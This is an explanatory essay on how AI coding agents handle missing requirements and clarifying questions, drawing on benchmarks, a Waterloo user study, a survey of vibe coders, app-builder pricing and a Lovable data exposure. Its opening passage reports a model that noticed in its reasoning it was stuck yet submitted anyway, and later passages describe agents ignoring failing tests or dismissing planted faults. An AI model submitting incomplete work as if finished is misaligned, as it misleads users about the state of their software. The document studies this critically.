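Some indirect evidence supports the conjecture. The training experiments show that rewarding good questions changes how a model asks, so the habit isn't inherent to language models. Trinh and colleagues had a model classify the causes of more than 3,600 failures. In 45% of the failures that the classifier labelled as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. We would expect this from a model that has learned to prioritise finishing.

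But pressure to finish can't be the whole explanation. The GPT models in the same experiment seldom noticed that anything was missing, a weakness that *Ambig-SWE* also found. They acted on wrong beliefs, and the option to ask a question hardly changed how they failed. In *ReqElicitGym*, however, GPT-5.2 asked almost 20 questions and learned little. Rewarding an agent for asking more often wouldn't fix that. Models also differ a lot on the same tasks, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did in Gulati and colleagues' office sessions.

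A more direct test would compare the same model before and after training on coding tasks. If the later version noticed as many gaps but asked about fewer of them, the reward for finishing would be the likely cause. If it also noticed fewer gaps, the training might have taught it to rely on common patterns instead of checking what the user wanted.

### Newer models and questions the user can't answer

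Most of the models in these experiments came out before the summer of 2026. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., October 2026) tests newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the related skill of finding requirements that the user doesn't know about.

In the paper's main example, the owner of an online shop asks the agent to add a way to retry payments because customers' payments keep timing out. The shop's records show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through already, so an agent that does exactly what she asked will charge customers twice. The agent could ask her what should happen after a timeout, but she doesn't know that these payments went through, so it has to read the records.

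The benchmark has 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The first request covers at most two of the requirements, and the agent can discover the rest from the project. With a complete specification, GPT-5.6 Sol met all five requirements in 64.1% of the tasks. With the incomplete request, it met them all in 10.9% on its first attempt and 29.7% after up to four attempts with feedback. MiMo-v2.6-Pro had the highest first-attempt score with the incomplete request, at 28.1%, compared with 81.3% when it had the complete specification.

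Part of the problem was how the models treated the request. When Liu and colleagues told them to treat it as evidence of what the user needed, rather than as the full specification, the models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt. This fits the idea that agents can notice more than they usually act on, but the models still did much worse than when they had a complete specification. In 21 of 100 failures the researchers examined, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it.

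Making a plan first didn't reliably help either. The share of requirements met fell from 68.8% to 55.3% for Kimi K3 and from 66.3% to 55.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but rose from 41.6% to 45.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents often stopped exploring too soon and wrote plans that covered only part of the task. They then carried out their own plans, whereas Lovable lets users correct a plan before the agent builds anything.

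These results don't show how often the new models ask questions when the user does know the answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, from November, are also newer than any model in these tests.

Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real sessions between people and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first request left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that people added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project. The yoga teacher has no existing app to study, so the agent can probably infer less about what she wants and has more reason to ask.

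## What questions and wrong guesses cost the people who use these tools

Each question an agent asks the yoga teacher takes time and patience to answer. Benchmarks measure little of this because a simulated user replies instantly and doesn't mind a repeated question. They also can't measure what happens to a real owner who doesn't notice a wrong guess for months.

### Twelve people build two interfaces each

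For *Thinking Inside the Box*, a study for the 2026 Graphics Interface conference, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues asked 12 people at the University of Waterloo to each build two web interfaces with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one for exploring alien planets and the other an encyclopedia of fantasy creatures. Participants built one interface by typing whatever prompts they liked and the other by answering guided questions before the model wrote any code. The researchers varied the order of the two methods and which topic went with each.

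The guided version starts with a description of one to three sentences and an optional list of the data to display, such as a creature's habitat and danger level. The tool then generates multiple-choice questions, each with a box for comments, in five categories:

- **Usage scenarios:** when and where people will use the interface.
- **Tone:** its mood and style.
- **Core interactions:** the main things people will do with it.
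- **Salience:** what should stand out and what should stay in the background.
- **Anti-features:** what the user wants to avoid.

Each category starts with three questions, so there are at least 15, and participants can request more. The tool condenses the answers into a single prompt.

| Measure | Effect of the guided questions | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 15.6 minutes longer | 8.4 to 25.9 longer | 0.002 |
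| Words typed to request revisions | 24 fewer | 8 to 56 fewer | 0.012 |
| "The final result reflected my intentions" (1–5) | 0.08 points higher | 0.84 lower to 0.93 higher | 0.984 |
| Feeling of ownership (1–5) | 0.50 points higher | 0.47 lower to 1.12 higher | 0.246 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equivalent. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the first two differences are significant. The two methods also didn't differ significantly on any of six measures of workload, such as effort and frustration.

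Total time therefore rose, even though participants typed less afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues write that the questions led to "significantly fewer iterations and revisions", but they report the number of words in the revision requests, not the number of requests. Participants could have sent just as many requests, each with fewer words. Typing twenty-four fewer words, about a sentence or two, is a small saving for a quarter of an hour.

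The researchers think much of the extra time was spent generating the questions and working through them. If participants answered only the first 15, the extra time comes to about a minute per question, including the wait. This is close to the one minute assumed in the invented booking app examples.

Eight of the 12 participants still preferred the guided questions. Ten said the questions made them think harder about what their site should include and look like. But seven found the process slow, and four felt it restricted their creativity. One of those four said the questions framed "the bounds for what the website would look like".

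The time difference is large enough to take seriously, at least for this tool, but the preference is much less certain. If people had no preference on average, a split at least as wide as eight to four would occur by chance about 39% of the time. The ratings are also consistent with a moderate benefit or harm, since the confidence interval for the first one extends almost a full point in each direction.

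The researchers did not assess the quality of the interfaces. If the questions prevented faults that participants wouldn't have noticed, the ratings would not reflect that benefit. Most participants were also fairly experienced, with a median self-rating of 4 out of 5 for programming. They built interfaces the researchers had assigned, so none of them had to run a business with the result.

The study also tested asking many questions at once, and none of its five categories covered who can see the data or what happens when a payment fails. The results are a reason to avoid a long questionnaire about style and layout, but they have little bearing on whether to ask the yoga teacher how many studios she has.

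### What real users do that simulated users don't

Three of the Waterloo participants got ideas from the multiple-choice options. One explained that even when an option didn't suit, "I can think of something better." A simulated user with a hidden specification normally doesn't get ideas from questions, because its wishes are already settled.

Four participants complained that the tool repeated itself. Unlike a simulated user, a bored person might choose options at random just to finish, and the agent would then build on answers the user never meant. The study didn't measure whether this happened.

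Some participants also wanted to see some output sooner. One said that free prompting gave a quick first sense of the output, and another disliked not being able to see where the guided process was going. An agent could meet this need by asking two or three questions, showing a rough page and then asking more. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which people start with free prompts and call up the guided questions when they need them.

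### Who plans and who checks

Most people in that study could program. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed a wider range of people who build software by prompting. Its 162 respondents were split equally among non-developers, novices and professional developers. The table gives median agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

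| Statement, in shortened form | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I plan tasks before prompting | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I let the AI generate most or all of the code | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| I give the AI detailed context | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| If there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

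Non-developers said they planned about as much as professionals, though all the other differences between the two groups were statistically significant. "Planning" may mean different things to different people, since a professional might sketch the database while a yoga teacher lists the pages she wants. Non-developers also gave the AI less context, so it probably had to guess at more decisions.

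About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it. The only people who reported never checking were non-developers. Yet all three groups tended to agree that the code was useful for prototypes but often flawed. Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap". If they are right, warning the yoga teacher that her app may contain mistakes won't help much, because she already suspects it and doesn't know where to look.

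These findings rely on people's own accounts of their habits, and the differences between groups are modest. Group membership explained only about 7% of the variation in how readily respondents gave up on debugging, and 4 or 5% in prompting again. The groups also overlap. Of 96 people who reported their experience twice, about four weeks apart, 25 put themselves in a different group the second time.

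Coding practice seems to matter more than whether someone is a developer. Once Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how long people had used these tools and how many hours they coded without them, being a developer no longer predicted who checked. People who did more of their own coding checked more often. Among non-developers, 46% never coded without AI, so they had little chance to develop this habit.

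Most non-developers (65%) used vibe coding for hobbies or creative projects, where a wrong guess may waste only their own time. But 28% used it for paid work, as the yoga teacher does. A wrong guess about privacy could harm her clients, who never saw the prompt or had a chance to check the app.

### Failures that look like success

An app is hard to check when its failures look like success. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build a speaker scheduler, a task board, a shopping app and an image gallery. Every app went through four scripted stages: a first version, a new feature, a reorganisation and a change to a feature. The researchers wrote down what they expected before each app was built, then checked the results by hand. They found 23 distinct failures and sorted them into five types.

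Vir and colleagues don't separate missing requirements from coding errors, but their examples allow a rough sorting:

| Type of failure | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The screen doesn't match the data | Clicking a small picture opened a different one | Coding error |
| A later change drops an earlier rule | Speakers could occupy several time slots after a request to allow several speakers per slot | The agent lost a stated rule, or thought the new request replaced it |
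| A control does nothing | The task board invited users to drag cards to an archive, but dragging had no effect | Coding error in a feature that the screen advertised |
| A later change breaks a feature | Task cards stopped showing their status after the board became a whiteboard | Coding error |
| The app doesn't save data properly | Lovable's scheduler lost its list of speakers when the page reloaded | The request implied that the app should save the list but apparently didn't say so |

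Clarifying questions would have prevented few of these problems. For example, nobody would want the app to lose their speaker list when they reload the page, so Lovable should save it without asking. A question would more likely have helped with the dropped rule. When the user asked for several speakers per slot, the agent could have asked whether each speaker should still have only one slot.

However, the study's method made missing preferences hard to find. The same researchers wrote the requests and the expectations, so they knew what they wanted and could put most of it into words, which many real owners can't. The study is better evidence that apps can contain many silent coding errors than that unasked questions are harmless.

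It can't show which failures ordinary users catch, because the researchers did all the checking. They plan a study with vibe coders but haven't run it. The yoga teacher would probably notice a wrong picture at the first click, and a lost client list the next time she opened the app. She would discover a dropped rule only if someone broke it. Unlike the simulated user in *Asuka-Bench*, she would have to think of each test herself.

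Vir and colleagues' tool, FlowCheck, is meant to make such tests easier to write. In one of their examples, a shopping app displays "Discount applied!" but the total stays the same. The user clicks the "Apply" button and then the total, which creates the rule that pressing the button must change the total. FlowCheck turns this rule into a search of the code for any path where pressing the button doesn't change the total, so the user never has to read the code.

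To test FlowCheck, the researchers had an agent plant 30 faults in four apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. The tool flagged all 30 with no false alarms, while the best of three AI models found 26 when asked to look for bugs. Some models noticed a planted fault but dismissed it. One noted that only a single product had a quantity limit and concluded that the lack of a limit on the others was "likely intentional".

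The researchers wrote the rules first and designed the faults to break them, so the perfect score shows only that the tool can check a rule once somebody has thought of it. The tool's language could fully express and check only 11 of the 23 failures that arose naturally. The tool also can't fully check apps built with popular frameworks such as React. The teacher could specify that pressing "Cancel" in the booking app must free a place in the class, but she would have to think of that rule first.

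### The bill for a question, a plan and a correction

Lovable charges in credits. *Lovable Free Plan 2026*, from the price-comparison site CostBench, lists the Pro plan at $25 a month for 100 credits, or $0.25 each. Subscribers also get five build credits a day, so the average price is lower for anyone who uses those. The next table applies the $0.25 price to the rates and examples in Lovable's documentation. Lovable warns that actual charges vary by project.

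| Step | Credits | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A message in Chat mode | Usually less than 1, or free within the daily allowance | $0 to about $0.25 |
| A message in Plan mode that leads to a question | 1 | $0.25 |
| A message in Plan mode that leads to a plan | 1 | $0.25 |
| Turning a button grey | 0.5 | $0.13 |
| Adding a login system | 1.2 | $0.30 |
| Building a landing page with images | 2 | $0.50 |
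| A long build, up to the point where Lovable pauses to check in | 20 | $5.00 |

Suppose the yoga teacher describes her app in Plan mode, and Lovable asks her questions, then writes a plan from her answers. If Lovable counts her answers as a new message, as it does with feedback on a plan, she has spent two credits, or $0.50. Any research by additional agents costs extra, and Lovable bills the build separately.

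That is four times the price of changing a button's colour, so paying for questions about colour makes no sense. If a wrong guess about the number of studios led to a 20-credit rebuild, the questions and the plan would break even by preventing one such rebuild every ten times they were used. The 20 credits are only an illustration, since Lovable gives no example of a correction that large.

For most owners, time matters more than these sums. If the teacher values her time at $30 an hour, the extra 15.6 minutes in the Waterloo study would be worth $7.80, far more than the two credits cost. Credits matter more on the free tier, which provides five a day and at most 30 a month. The questions and the plan would use 40% of a day's credits, and she might have to wait until the next day to finish her app.

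Lovable has since made it cheaper to talk before building. On September 24, 2026, it announced on its *Blog* that "You can now chat with Lovable for free." The free chat is a daily allowance in Chat mode, after which each message typically costs a fraction of a credit. An earlier version of Lovable's *Credits and usage* described this pricing as temporary, through October 31. The current documentation still includes the allowance and gives no end date.

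The offer doesn't cover Plan mode, but the teacher can open Chat mode and write, "What do you need to know before you build my booking app?" She can work out the answers there, then switch to Plan mode once. Lovable recommends a similar order.

A tool may also charge users to correct a wrong guess but not to fix a crash. In May 2026, Lovable's "Try to fix" button used no credits, so the teacher could have an error repaired for free if her booking page crashed. But if the agent wrongly guessed that clients could cancel at any time, the page would still work and the button would have no error to fix. She would have to use credits to request the change.

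Replit users can't know the exact price of a request in advance, because it depends on how much work the request takes. In Power and Max modes, Replit charges for planning as it does for any other request, even if no code changes. Subscribers can also plan in Free Mode, within an allowance. On either builder, users can therefore settle the details first without paying extra if they pick the right mode and stay within the limit.

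On Netlify, a mistake costs more to fix after the site is published. Netlify charges 15 credits each time a user publishes a new version of a live site, but nothing for previews. If the teacher finds a wrong guess in the preview, she pays only for the agent's work on the correction, but if she finds it after publishing, she also pays another 15 credits to replace the live version.

### When "public" meant more than users thought

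Counting only what users lose leaves out harm to other people. In April 2026, a Lovable user reported on X that they had been able to download another user's source code and read a project's full chat history. According to the startup news site Sifted, the user said the history included people's emails, names and dates of birth, and posted screenshots that appeared to confirm it. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), thousands of projects were affected.

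Part of the explanation is Lovable's old default, which treated a public project like one on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone could see both the code and the conversation with the agent. The company later admitted that this was confusing. It said many users thought "public" meant only that others could see their published app, according to the technology news site The Stack. A programmer might have guessed the wider meaning, but a yoga teacher who wants clients to find her timetable would naturally choose "public".

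For some time, users on the free plan had no private option. In a statement included in CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*, Lovable says private projects became available on the free plan in May 2025. However, a July 2025 copy of Lovable's *Plans and Messaging limits* still lists them only under the paid plan. By December 2025, Lovable had made all new projects private by default.

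The other part was a software error. The security firm Halborn explains that Lovable had also closed off the chats of older public projects in December. In February 2026, while reorganising its permissions, Lovable accidentally made the chats on public projects visible again. Even a user who had answered every question carefully couldn't have foreseen that.

A clearly worded question could still have reduced the harm. "Should this project be public or private?" would have repeated the word "public", which people misunderstood. Almost anyone would have said no if asked, "May strangers read your code and everything you write to me?" A user who then chose a private project would also have avoided the February error, which affected public projects. A user without a private option could at least have kept her clients' details out of the chat.

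When almost everyone would give the same answer, though, a private default protects people without the agent having to ask. The agent can wait to ask until the teacher wants to share something, and then tell her exactly what other people will see. Lovable gave its enterprise customers stronger protection in May 2025, when it stopped them from making new projects public at all. That was about seven months before private became the default for everyone.
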